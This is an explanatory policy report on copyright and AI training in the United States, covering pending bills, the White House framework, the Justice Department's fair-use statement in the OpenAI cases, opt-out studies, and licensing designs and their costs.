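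Durbin objected that this would leave Baldacci to prove that he had lost money. Lee replied that the developer has the initial burden. He said Meta and Anthropic had met it with evidence that their models did not produce infringing copies, and that the authors had not rebutted that evidence. Lee described the procedure fairly, but authors usually have to pay experts to gather evidence of market harm. Following his advice would also mean a long delay, because the appeals courts have not yet ruled on generative models.

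### Free speech and the Constitution

Scholars who side with authors have invoked the Constitution. Viswanathan, who teaches constitutional law, told the senators that the Constitution enshrines the incentives that unlicensed training threatens. Nguyen and Porter write that AI is undermining the "constitutional values of human creativity." The copyright clause permits a measure like Blackburn's amendment but does not require it.

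The First Amendment may limit how far Congress can go. When the Supreme Court upheld longer copyright terms in 2003, it described fair use as one of copyright law's "built-in First Amendment accommodations." A developer could argue that Congress cannot remove that safeguard for AI training, or create a separate claim with no fair use defense. Blackburn's amendment is more likely to survive such a challenge than S. 2367, because it would leave fair use intact for critics, teachers and reporters who are not building AI, while S. 2367 restricts the use of facts about people, which copyright has never protected.

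Blackburn's summary of the draft mentions no exception for research, so a university that trained a model on news articles to study political bias might need a license from every newspaper whose articles it used.

### Models already trained

If the developer trained its chatbot on the bridge article in 2025 and Congress passed S. 2367 in 2027, the reporter probably could not sue over the original training. The bill has no effective date, so it would apply from enactment, and courts presume that a new law does not create liability for past conduct unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. She could argue that the developer still "exploits" her article whenever it sells access to the chatbot, but she would have to show that the finished model meaningfully uses the article. Her case would be much stronger if the model could reproduce the text.

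Blackburn's draft would take effect 180 days after enactment. Manatt expects its fair use provision to influence the pending lawsuits. According to Blackburn's summary, the provision "makes clear" that unlicensed training is not fair use, so copyright owners would argue that it confirms what the law has always been. Courts sometimes accept that argument. Developers would answer that Congress would not have needed to amend the law if training had already been unlawful. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that specifies which training the amendment covers.

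The COPIED Media Act would have the least effect on existing models because it bans using labeled works "in order to train," and most older works had no labels when developers copied them. A developer with a large collection from 2023 could probably keep using it to train new models, while a new competitor would have to collect from pages that increasingly carried labels. The bill could favor the companies that copied the most before it passed.

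An order to stop would also be hard to carry out. A developer can easily delete the bridge article from its files, but the only reliable way to remove everything the model learned from it is to train the model again without it. None of the bills specifies whether a court should order retraining or only award money.

### Open-weight models

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall those copies, so the model would remain in circulation even if a creator won a lawsuit.

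S. 2367 covers training a model that its provider sells, licenses "or otherwise use[s]," which would include most free releases. A university that earned nothing from its model would have no profits to triple, but could still owe $1,000 to each person whose work it used. The bill also allows suits against anyone who "aided and abetted" the use of covered data. That might include an organization that knowingly supplied a collection of scraped articles.

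The COPIED Media Act would treat the university more leniently because its ban covers only commercial purposes. The bill is less clear about a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its other products, although a court would probably consider that commercial.

People who download the model could also be sued. Suppose a small company adapts an open-weight model to summarize local news, using only articles it has licensed. The company may have no way to find out what the original model was trained on. Under a broad reading of "derives from" in Blackburn's draft, the newspaper could sue over the company's summaries because the original developer had trained on the bridge article. The drafters could protect such companies by limiting liability for training to whoever did it, and by keeping the substantial similarity test for output.

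Such a limit would leave the newspaper with little recourse if the original developer was abroad. US copyright law generally does not cover copying done entirely in another country, so a foreign developer could train a model there and post it online for Americans to use. The draft would require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive legal papers before deploying a product in the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation, otherwise a harsh critic of the draft, supports this requirement. It would make foreign developers easier to sue, but it would not make copying in another country infringement under US law.

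## The White House proposal to leave the question to the courts

The White House does not want Congress to decide whether developers need permission to train on copyrighted works. Its *National Policy Framework* (2026), a set of legislative recommendations released on March 20, says the administration believes such training "does not violate copyright laws." It acknowledges opposing arguments and supports letting the courts settle the matter. Less than six months later, the Justice Department urged Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI cases in New York, to rule that training is fair use.

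### What the White House asks of Congress

The White House asks Congress to avoid "any actions that would impact the judiciary's resolution" of the fair use question. Senator Blackburn's draft would clearly affect that resolution, because it would write an answer into the Copyright Act. So would a bill declaring that training is lawful. S. 2367 is harder to classify because courts could still decide fair use, but a developer that won on fair use could still owe money under the bill's separate claim. The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act probably fall outside the request, since they would give copyright owners more information without changing the law that judges apply.

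The White House would let Congress help copyright owners negotiate licenses as a group, but not address "when or whether such licensing is required." It also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. That might override A.B. 2013, the California law that makes developers summarize their training data, so owners could lose a source of information while they waited for the courts. The White House also asks Congress to monitor the rulings and consider whether creators need more protection, so the wait need not be permanent.

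Copyright owners welcomed the framework at first. The Copyright Alliance (2026) was pleased that the White House would leave fair use to judges, which it said had long been its own view. In the same statement, it praised the training provisions in Blackburn's draft, which would take the question away from judges. The Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI* called the approach a concession to creators.

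*Trump's copyright deal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), by the law professor Edward Lee, describes the framework as an attempt to "thread the needle." Lee argues that fair use and licensing can coexist, and notes that Google set up a program to pay news publishers despite winning fair use rulings on image search and Google Books. But Google was paying to feature the publishers' news, so the example does not show that developers would pay for training if they didn't have to.

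### The Justice Department's statement

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest in *In re OpenAI* on September 1, 2026. A federal statute lets it file one in any pending case without the court's permission, and the judge may ignore the statement. According to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026), the department addressed The New York Times's claims in particular but said its reasoning also applied to the book authors' cases.

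The statement covers only the use of works in training. The department left open how developers acquire and store the works, and what should happen when a model's output reproduces them. Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI* notes that the statement sidestepped piracy. Stein could therefore accept every argument in the statement and still find OpenAI liable for keeping pirated books, the issue on which Anthropic lost in *Bartz*.

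Five news organizations responded on September 28. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that they asked Stein to give the statement no weight because, they said, the department had ignored the case record and the Copyright Office. The department had mentioned the Office, but only to attack it. It called the Register's reasoning on market dilution "threadbare," as Sag recounts, and argued that judges owe her no deference under a 2024 Supreme Court decision on how courts should treat agencies' readings of statutes. The department's argument is probably correct, but Stein owes its own reading no deference either.

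### Whether training is transformative

The department called training "exceedingly transformative." For example, residents read the newspaper article from the previous section to learn that the mayor wants to close the bridge, while a developer, in the department's account, uses it to work out statistical relationships among words so that the finished model can translate a letter or edit an email. The department relied on a 2021 decision in which the Supreme Court let Google copy computer code for a new smartphone system, and argued that the case for training is even stronger. It added that OpenAI's commercial purpose should matter little when the use is this transformative.

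Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy director of the Patent and Trademark Office, replied in an article excerpted by Copyhype that the department would turn a narrow exception into a "blanket exemption" for very profitable companies. Mary Rasenberger, who heads the Authors Guild, told WIRED that the filing showed a "gross misunderstanding" of fair use.

The Copyright Office's 2025 report is more specific, placing different kinds of training along a spectrum, as Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains. The Office considers noncommercial research that cannot reproduce the works likely to be fair use, while copying novels from pirate sites to generate competing material is unlikely to qualify, especially if the developer could reasonably have bought a license. The department would replace that spectrum with a general rule for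 all training on text.

The department has good support on the first factor alone, because both trial judges who have ruled on generative models agreed that training is highly transformative. Its claim that judges must ignore a model's output when they assess the training is more doubtful. Sag, who agrees with most of the statement, finds this "a little bit too categorical." He argues that if a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels reliably produced close imitations of them, it would be artificial to treat that output as irrelevant to why the developer copied the books. This exception probably would not hurt OpenAI, whose expert found that verbatim reproduction was very rare.

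### Whether competition from AI counts as harm

The department argued that the fourth factor covers only "significant substitutive competition," meaning a use that replaces the author's own expression. Training doesn't show the bridge article to anyone, so it cannot replace the article. A chatbot might later write its own story about the bridge and take some of the newspaper's readers, but the department would not count that loss unless the two stories were substantially similar.

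The department therefore called Judge Chhabria's reasoning on dilution in *Kadrey* "deeply flawed" and accused him of treating training and output as a single use. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to study how his sentences worked. It argued that under Chhabria's reasoning, Didion might have owed Hemingway money whenever her later books competed with his.

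The Didion comparison has the same weakness as Judge Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because an AI model can write much faster than any person. Unions representing actors, screenwriters and musicians objected on behalf of the people whose work developers use. In a joint brief, they accused OpenAI of "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people," according to an excerpt on Copyhype.

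The department's argument about separate uses is stronger, but the Third Circuit's decision in *ROSS* later that month counts against it. A post linked in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (2026) reports that ROSS had told the Third Circuit about the statement. The court still counted competition from output that contained no headnotes, though ROSS was a direct rival to Westlaw and its system was not generative.

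The department also asked Stein to weigh the public benefits of language models, which it said "far outweigh any competitive harm," as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Like the authors' evidence of harm, this claim does not separate training on copyrighted works from AI in general. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text could also edit emails. The relevant benefit is how much better a model becomes when its developer can also train on copyrighted works without permission.

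### National security

The department warned that making developers pay would help foreign adversaries "who are not so encumbered" (Constantin, 2026, *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*). It also argued that models help national security officials analyze the facts in newspaper articles. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who signed the statement, wrote on social media that the administration would not let a "plainly incorrect understanding of copyright law" put the country at a disadvantage (Waldvogel, 2026, *DOJ urges judge to rule for OpenAI, Microsoft in N.Y. Times lawsuit*).

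Graham James, a spokesman for The New York Times, answered that "both AI and creators can thrive" if the companies pay fairly. Stewart also says the country can both lead in AI and protect copyright.

The government also has a narrower option under an existing statute, which lets it authorize a contractor to copy works on its behalf. The copyright owner can then claim compensation from the government but cannot stop the copying. A company could train a model for intelligence analysts this way whatever Stein decides. The department did not contend that the government had authorized OpenAI's copying, and the statute would hardly cover a chatbot sold to the public. The department's security argument therefore depends mostly on the general strength of the US industry. Sag would be surprised to see a judge cite this argument as a reason to interpret the fair use provision a particular way, though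 he thinks it might influence judges "below the surface."

### Licensing costs and smaller publishers

According to the department, a duty to license would also reduce competition within the United States. Only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, giving them an "oligopoly" on training. The fees would also act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies" with big archives. The department argued that smaller publishers would gain little from the fees but can use language models to compete with the established outlets.

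The plaintiffs do not all fit that description, since they include The Intercept and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting. Matt Topic, The Intercept's lawyer, told the outlet's own reporter that the department's position would cause an "uncompensated transfer of IP rights from news organizations to tech companies" (Hurowitz (2026), in *Trump Admin Tells Court*). Vivek Shah, chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, another plaintiff, called the argument muddled. He complained that the department says licensing is cumbersome but takes no position on whether a licensing system is feasible (Fischer and Flynn (2026), in *DOJ's copyright filing took key agencies by surprise*).

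The regional newspaper might well use a language model to edit its articles more cheaply, but the savings may not make up for the lost advertising if a chatbot summarizes the bridge story for people who would have visited the newspaper's website. Under the department's statement, the newspaper could still sue over a summary that copied its wording, but it could not use the lost readers as an argument against the training.

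The point about startups is more convincing. If a developer paid $3,000 per book, roughly the rate in the *Bartz* settlement, a million books would cost $3 billion, which the largest companies could pay but a startup could not. But this weakens the department's security argument, because the companies that build the country's strongest models could afford to keep building them.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if the main obstacle is finding the owners rather than paying them. Sag thinks it is, and criticizes the department for not explaining this well. He argues that organizations such as ASCAP, which licenses public performances of music, can handle millions of rights, but that nobody could do the same for the billions involved in training a leading model.

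### Whether the administration is being consistent

The framework and the statement can be read as a single policy. The White House had already said it considered training lawful. It asked Congress not to change the law while the cases were pending, but it never promised that the executive branch would stay silent. The department gave the court an argument that Stein can reject, whereas he would have to follow a statute.

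The phrase "allowing the Courts to resolve this issue" can also be read as implying neutrality. The Recording Academy seems to have read it that way when it called the framework a concession. Stewart accuses the department of breaking with the administration's "previously more balanced stance." On this view, the White House tried to influence the courts after telling Congress not to.

The first reading fits the wording better, but the two documents conflict in a more important way. Lowenstein Sandler's lawyers understand the department to argue that judges should not impose mandatory licensing, because that is an unresolved policy question better suited to legislation or the market. The White House, however, asks Congress not to address whether licensing is required. If judges and legislators both followed this advice, neither would require a license, and developers would get the result they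 want without Congress voting for it.

The department's policy claims make it harder to defend leaving the question to the courts. Congress can hold hearings and call economists to examine whether license fees would create an oligopoly or weaken national security, while Stein has to decide this, if at all, from the evidence that the parties and their allies submit.

### Surprised agencies and a letter from House Democrats

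The statement surprised officials at the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, according to Fischer and Flynn's sources. Both agencies declined to comment. Fischer and Flynn call the lack of coordination notable but not shocking, given that the administration was already trying to remove the Register. They also report that no career antitrust attorneys signed the statement. This is weak evidence of irregularity, because a copyright filing would not normally need their signatures. However, this one did make predictions about market concentration.

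In November, Representative Chellie Pingree, a Maine Democrat, circulated a letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche. Seven House members, none of them Republicans, had signed the version that *Democrats probe DOJ's role in OpenAI copyright fight* (Fischer, 2026) described on November 17. Twelve had signed by the time Copyhype excerpted a later report that week.

The members asked why the department had intervened when the White House supported leaving the question to the courts, and why it had not consulted the two agencies. They requested every draft of the statement and the names of any outside companies that had supplied legal analysis or briefing materials. They wanted answers by the end of November. The department did not immediately respond to Fischer's request for comment. Giella discussed the statement on November 26 and mentioned no reply.

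Some of the lobbying was public. TechSpot reported in 2025 that OpenAI was looking to the administration's AI Action Plan for help on fair use. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reports that in October the Chamber of Progress, which technology companies fund, asked President Trump to order the department to intervene in the copyright cases. The group wanted the department to support the argument that training is fair use by opposing large class actions and heavily compounded statutory damages. The department's statement is mainly about fair use itself, so the request shows that the industry wanted help but not that it shaped the statement.

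Twelve members of the minority party cannot force the department to hand over its drafts. Once Democrats take control of the House in January, a committee could subpoena the drafts. The department would probably resist, arguing that its internal legal discussions are confidential, but it would have a harder time withholding what outside companies had sent.

### The case for researchers and readers

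Many people who support fair use do not particularly want to help OpenAI. Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026) agrees with the Justice Department's conclusion but says the department has no credibility, and complains that the federal government has seldom defended fair use. McSherry and Noble argue that the lawsuits affect billions of people who are not represented in them, including researchers, journalists and people with disabilities. EFF filed its own brief in *In re OpenAI* on October 30 to make that argument.

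Suppose a historian wants to trace how American newspapers described polio over fifty years. She has to copy millions of articles so that software can count and compare the words, but she publishes only charts and a few short quotations. If she needed a license for each article, she would have to find thousands of owners, many of them defunct. AI developers copy works in much the same way, so a ruling that they need permission could affect her too, even if the judge was thinking only of chatbots.

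Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) cites studies finding that researchers use these methods more often in countries whose copyright law protects them. This is consistent with copyright discouraging the work, although those countries may also differ in how much research they fund. People with disabilities have benefited from fair use more directly. In 2014 the Second Circuit held that fair use allowed university libraries to scan whole books to make them accessible to readers who cannot use print.

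EFF (2026) made a related argument in its brief in the *Mosaic* case, that fair use should not depend on where the data came from. The historian might use a collection that someone else assembled years ago, with no record of who gave permission. If a pirated source ruled out fair use, she could be liable for a problem she had no way to discover. The objection is persuasive for someone in her position, but much less so for a company that knowingly downloads millions of books from a shadow library.

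Libraries have taken the same side in court. In September 2025 their associations joined EFF, the Internet Archive and two other groups in a brief supporting ROSS, according to the Library Copyright Alliance's *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief* (2025). But AI development also burdens libraries. An article excerpted by Copyhype reports that AI bots are swarming university libraries' websites and quotes a warning that this gives institutions "a disincentive" to put their collections online. Readers could lose access to those collections even if every copy the bots made was fair use.

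Congress could protect the historian without deciding the case in OpenAI's favor. For example, it could exempt research that does not release a model able to write competing works, or protect people who reasonably relied on someone else's collection. The public-interest argument is therefore a strong reason to draft a training law carefully, but a weaker reason to have no law, unless one doubts that Congress would get the exceptions right. That doubt is reasonable, because Blackburn's summary includes no research exception.

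### Competition with China

The R Street Institute's *Hollywood vs. Silicon Valley and the Future of America's AI Leadership* argues that the content industry threatens the US position in AI, and lists DeepSeek and Qwen as Chinese rivals. The department's version of this argument assumes that copyright does not hold foreign developers back.

Chinese law does restrict AI developers on paper. The government's interim rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to train on data from lawful sources and respect others' intellectual property. China's copyright statute has no express exception for commercial AI training. Chinese courts have also held AI services liable over images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman, although those cases were mainly about the services' output, not their training.

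In practice, at least one Chinese developer has used pirated books. In a 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model, DeepSeek reported using about a million e-books from Anna's Archive, a shadow library. Meta and Anthropic downloaded pirated books too, so this does not show that Chinese developers copy more freely than American ones did. The clearer difference is that Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion, while no Chinese developer is known to have paid anything comparable. The phrase "not so encumbered" therefore fairly describes enforcement in China so far, but it describes Chinese law poorly.

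A US licensing requirement would probably widen that gap if it applied only to training in the United States. A developer in China would pay nothing, and an American developer could avoid the requirement by training in a country with looser rules, such as Japan or Singapore. Authors would then receive little, and the United States would lose some of the training work.

Congress could instead apply the duty to any company that sells a model in the United States, wherever it trained the model. Constantin points out that the EU's AI Act similarly applies its copyright obligations to every provider that puts a model on the European market, regardless of where the training took place. These obligations are lighter than a duty to license, since they mainly require a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners' opt-outs. And the statement that they apply to training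 abroad appears in a recital, an explanatory passage that does not bind companies by itself. Still, American developers that sell in Europe already face some of the restrictions the department fears.

A rule based on sales would put American and Chinese companies on the same footing for US customers. It would be hard to enforce against open-weight models, and in other countries American developers would still bear a cost that their Chinese competitors did not. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) quotes the department as warning that "paid licensing" would put US companies at a disadvantage, and to that extent the department is right. The size of the disadvantage would depend on the price of a license, how long it takes to get one, and how much worse a model becomes without the works its developer cannot license.

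## Licensing systems Congress could create

If developers need permission to train, they need a practical way to get it from the owners of millions of works. Giella lists voluntary deals, collective licensing organizations like those in music, compulsory licenses and opt-outs among the options for the next Congress. Companies can already make individual deals, but only Congress could create a compulsory license or a statutory opt-out. It could also make collective licenses easier to set up.

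The table includes one hybrid, the extended collective license, which some European countries use for purposes other than AI. Under this system, an organization that represents many owners gets authority to license all works of a certain kind, including those of non-members, but owners can opt out.

| Design | Who sets the price | Whether an owner can refuse | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
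| Individual deal | The owner and the developer | Yes | Whoever controls the rights |
| Collective license | An organization and the developer | Yes, by not joining | Members, by the organization's formula |
| Extended collective license | An organization and the developer | Yes, by opting out | Members and non-members |
| Compulsory license | The law, or officials it appoints | No | All owners, at the set rate |
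| Opt-out | Nobody, because the use is free | Yes, by objecting in the prescribed way | Nobody, unless an owner objects and then sells a license |

An individual deal lets the copyright owner refuse to license a work, but the owner is often not the author. The U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, cites a news story that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million from AI deals and gave its authors no way to opt out.

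### Collective and compulsory licenses in music

The songwriter from earlier sections already deals with both kinds of license. When a restaurant plays her songs, it normally pays an organization such as ASCAP or BMI for a blanket license, which covers every song in the catalog. The organization collects fees from many businesses, estimates how often they play each song, and divides the money between songwriters and publishers. She can choose not to join, but if she does, she can't easily turn away a particular restaurant, because court-supervised agreements with the Justice Department require ASCAP and BMI to license any business that applies. If the organization and the business can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it.

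A compulsory license lets a band make its own recording of a song that a songwriter has already released. The band doesn't need her consent, and she can't demand more than the rate set by three federal Copyright Royalty Judges. The band must give notice and pay that rate, which is about 13 cents for each CD or download in 2026. If it sells 10,000 downloads, the songwriter and her publisher share about $1,300.

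Both systems would be harder to run for AI training because there are no plays to count. A developer may copy each song once and then run the finished model millions of times. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a study of openly licensed training data, points out that tracing an output back to the works that influenced it is still a research problem. The organization would therefore need another way to divide the money. Equal shares per song would pay the owner of 10,000 rarely played jingles far more than the writer of one hit. Shares based on streaming numbers would pay almost nothing for an obscure recording, however much the model learned from it.

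### Opting out in Europe

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations. Developers that comply do not have to pay for the remaining works.

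Most opt-outs are lines in a website's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may copy. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million websites in five EU countries in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. It was 4.3 percent in a random sample of Slovak domains, which avoids some of the gaps in the main lists.

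Website platforms, rather than site owners, chose many of these opt-outs. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform, disallows training by default, and that setting produced roughly three-quarters of the opt-outs on the Czech and Slovak lists. On platforms that opt out by default, 60 to 95 percent of sites carry the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners have to switch it on. The law is unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's choice.

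The low overall rate could mean that most owners don't mind AI training, or that they don't know about the setting. Either way, the default affects the outcome far more than the right to change it does. If Congress adopted an opt-out system, web hosts and shop platforms would make much of the decision for their customers through their default settings.

The system also relies on website operators, rather than copyright owners, to opt out. The songwriter can't edit the robots.txt file of a fan site that has posted her lyrics. For *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues removed every website that blocked AI crawlers from a large training collection, then searched the rest for 50-word passages that also appear on the New York Times website. The share of documents with such a passage fell by only a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.267 percent, in large part because other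 sites had republished the articles. An opt-out attached to the work itself, such as a registered fingerprint, would cover republished copies better than one attached to a website.

Outsiders have more trouble checking whether developers honor the opt-outs, because they can see a crawler's visits but not what a company trains on. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied 130 self-identified bots on their university's websites for 40 days. On one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt, each for two weeks. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Some apparent violations came from impostors using another bot's name. But in an earlier and much smaller test, six of the seven AI crawlers that visited had promised to obey robots.txt, and all six did.

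Both studies measured compliance with a voluntary convention, so they are only indirect evidence about the EU rule, which is enforceable by fines. A developer can comply if it wants to. *Apertus (2025)*, the technical report on the Swiss model of that name, describes applying websites' January 2025 opt-outs retroactively to web data collected since 2013. Most collections that are filtered for opt-outs reflect only the rules in force on the day of the crawl, so an owner's later objection doesn't remove material already collected.

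A crawler that follows robots.txt may still copy work the owner wanted to protect. Depending on the country, 20 to 42 percent of sites that block AI crawlers by name list only one company's crawlers, which leaves the rest free to copy. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement for robots.txt, argues that robots.txt can express a preference but can't serve as a licensing system. Robots.txt has no standard way to state a price.

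### Why joint bargaining raises antitrust risk

If 500 novelists agreed not to license any book for less than $5,000, they could violate antitrust law because they compete with one another, even though each could lawfully set that price alone. Antitrust law allows triple damages and sometimes criminal charges.

Collective licensing can still be legal under antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that a blanket music license was not automatically an antitrust violation, and an appeals court upheld the license the next year because broadcasters could still buy rights directly from songwriters. A new organization would therefore have a plausible defense, but it could still be sued. Two smaller music licensing organizations, SESAC and GMR, settled private antitrust suits.

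The White House asks Congress to consider letting rights holders "collectively negotiate compensation from AI providers, without incurring antitrust liability." Courts would still decide whether training is fair use. The 500 novelists could jointly propose a price, but a developer that considers training fair use could refuse to pay it, so the novelists' leverage would still come from the threat of lawsuits.

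The wording also leaves open whether the novelists could jointly refuse to license their books or only negotiate together, and Congress would have to choose. Being able to refuse as a group would give them, and any large publishers that joined them, much more power, because a developer could otherwise sign up the most willing authors one by one.

Copyright owners disagree about whether they need an exemption. The Authors Guild gave the Copyright Office draft text for one, while the trade groups for book publishers and film studios thought legislation premature or unnecessary. Studios can bargain with developers on their own, which novelists usually can't do, so the disagreement is unsurprising.

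### What the Copyright Office recommended

The Copyright Office concluded that voluntary licensing works in some fields and is most practical where a developer wants valuable material that comes in bulk, such as popular music or stock photographs, or where there are few copyright owners. The Office did not accept that existing deals prove licensing could cover all training material. Meta had told it that nobody could find, let alone negotiate with, the owners of material like online reviews.

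Compulsory licensing had almost no support from copyright owners or technology companies. Owners objected to losing control over their work, and technology companies objected to paying for a use they consider lawful. The Copyright Office also worried that a set rate would be hard to remove later. For example, the compulsory license for recording songs dates from 1909, and by the 1960s record companies considered it too important to give up, even though music copyright owners still opposed it in principle.

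The Copyright Office found opt-outs inconsistent with the basic principle that copying requires consent. But it thought that if Congress created an exception for training, an opt-out could at least let copyright owners keep some control. The opt-out would have to be simple enough for an individual author to use and clear enough for a startup to follow, and respecting robots.txt alone would not be enough.

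The Office advised letting the market develop and considering extended collective licensing if the market fails for a particular type of work. That order is sensible, but the Office didn't specify how to judge whether the market has failed or when to check. It also acknowledged that uncertainty about fair use distorts the market, since some developers buy licenses to avoid legal risk while others don't because they expect to win in court. A small number of deals in a field may therefore reflect the state of the law more than whether licensing can work there. Congress could ask the Office to report again once an appeals court has ruled on a generative model.

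### Deals and prices since the report

The market has grown since May 2025, but the parties seldom publish prices. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon pays The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year under their 2025 deal. The deal lets Amazon train its models and also show summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, so the price of training alone is unknown.

In music, lawsuits have led to licensing deals. Universal settled with the music generator Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with Suno a month later. Both labels announced plans for licensed services in 2026 and said artists could choose whether to take part. They did not disclose what the AI companies would pay.

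The clearest public price for a single book comes from a deal that HarperCollins offered authors for some of its older nonfiction. Authors revealed the terms in November 2024. An AI company would pay $5,000 per title for three years of use, the author and publisher would split the money equally, and authors could decline. The *Bartz* settlement's figure of about $3,000 per book covers only past copying.

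### What a collection of books would cost

The table uses a collection of 200,000 books, about the size of Books3. It assumes that every book is under copyright and costs the same, that each author has one book in the collection and splits the money equally with a publisher, and that finding and paying the owners costs nothing.

| | *Bartz* settlement | HarperCollins deal |
|---|---|---|
| Price per book | $3,000 | $5,000 |
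| Cost of 200,000 books | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Author's share | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| What the money buys | Release from past claims | Three years of use |

If five developers each bought the HarperCollins license, the author would receive $12,500 over three years, or a little over $4,000 a year. Most novelists would welcome the money but could not live on it. The price could also be lower, because HarperCollins was licensing selected titles, and a developer that needed 200,000 would expect a discount.

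Books are a small part of a large model's training data. At 100,000 words per book and 1.3 tokens per word, the collection contains 26 billion tokens. Qwen3 8B, a small Chinese model that Kandpal and colleagues use for comparison, was trained on 36 trillion. Buying that much text at the HarperCollins rate per token would cost about $1.4 trillion, more than any developer could pay.

Estimates of licensing costs are far apart partly because they cover different works. The investment firm a16z told the Copyright Office that paying each owner more than a negligible amount would cost developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year." It was referring to the whole training collection, including web pages, while authors' groups are usually referring to books. If a developer paid a dollar for each of a billion web pages, it would spend $1 billion, and a blogger with 50 posts would get $50.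 Hugging Face, which hosts open models, called this kind of result the "worst of both worlds" because it would shut out small developers and barely help creators.

Requiring licenses only for professionally published works would cost far less than requiring them for the whole web, and would send the money to people who make a living from their work. But Congress would have to define "professionally published" and decide whether developers could use everything else for free.

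### Models trained without unlicensed works

Developers could avoid license fees if free material were good enough. Kandpal and colleagues collected eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse, including government documents, research papers, computer code and old books. They used it to train two models, called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The first beat models of the same size and amount of training, such as Meta's original Llama, on more than half of the tests. It was strong in coding and academic subjects but weaker in everyday common sense, perhaps because the collection has few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

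Qwen3 8B did better on most tests, but it had 36 times as much training text as the first Comma model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copyright. It does point to a shortage of training text. To train the second Comma model on 2 trillion tokens, the researchers had to repeat some sources up to 16 times.

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *open-sci-ref-0.02* by training models of 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of different data, with everything else the same. A model trained on well-filtered ordinary web pages averaged 0.57 across 11 tests, compared with 0.50 for one trained on the Comma data and 0.47 for one trained on Common Corpus, another open collection. Comma compares less well here than in the first study, probably because the web data was better filtered than the data used to train the older Llama models. The tests also left out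 coding, where Comma is strongest.

A third collection, MixtureVitae, scored 0.56. It adds a lot of mathematics, reasoning exercises and text written by other models. Most of its advantage over Comma came from two tests where such material helps. On the other nine, it scored 0.59, against 0.64 for the web data. Kandpal and colleagues excluded model-written text because its legal status is unclear when the model that wrote it had trained on unlicensed works.

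Honoring opt-outs reduces a model's performance much less than using only open material. When Fan and colleagues removed websites that blocked AI crawlers, they lost 8 percent of their data, but the average score of a small model hardly changed (42.8 with the sites removed, 42.5 with them included). The score was 42.6 when they also removed 1,158 news publishers. Leaving out major medical publishers, however, made the model noticeably worse on medical knowledge.

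These results suggest that medical publishers could charge more for training than newspapers could, at least for old articles whose facts appear elsewhere. They provide little evidence about novels, because the tests are mostly multiple-choice and don't measure how well a model writes fiction. All of these models are also tiny by current standards, so the gaps may not be the same size in the largest ones.

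Requiring licenses for music and pictures would disrupt developers less than requiring them for all text. The Copyright Office found image generators, such as Adobe's Firefly, whose developers say they trained only on material they had permission to use. Fairly Trained, a nonprofit that checks whether developers had licenses, certified more music models than any other type.

### Whether license fees would entrench large developers

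Individual deals favor large developers and large rights holders. A startup would owe as much as Google for the 200,000 books and would also have to negotiate with hundreds of publishers. Developers would have little reason to spend time on an author with one book when they could sign a publisher with 10,000.

Fees based on revenue would reduce the first problem. Suppose an organization licensed all 200,000 books for 5 percent of a developer's revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would pay $1 billion, or $5,000 per book. A startup with $2 million would pay $100,000, or 50 cents per book. The Copyright Office thought such terms might attract smaller developers. Revenue-based fees work poorly for open-weight models, because the developer may earn nothing from a model that thousands of other companies use. Meta told the Office that no company could afford fees based on how others use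 its models, or even track that use.

Startups could begin with open data, as the Comma team did, and license only the works their products need. A company building a medical assistant, for example, might license a few journals. A licensing duty would make it harder to compete with the largest companies in general-purpose chatbots, but smaller companies could still build specialized products.

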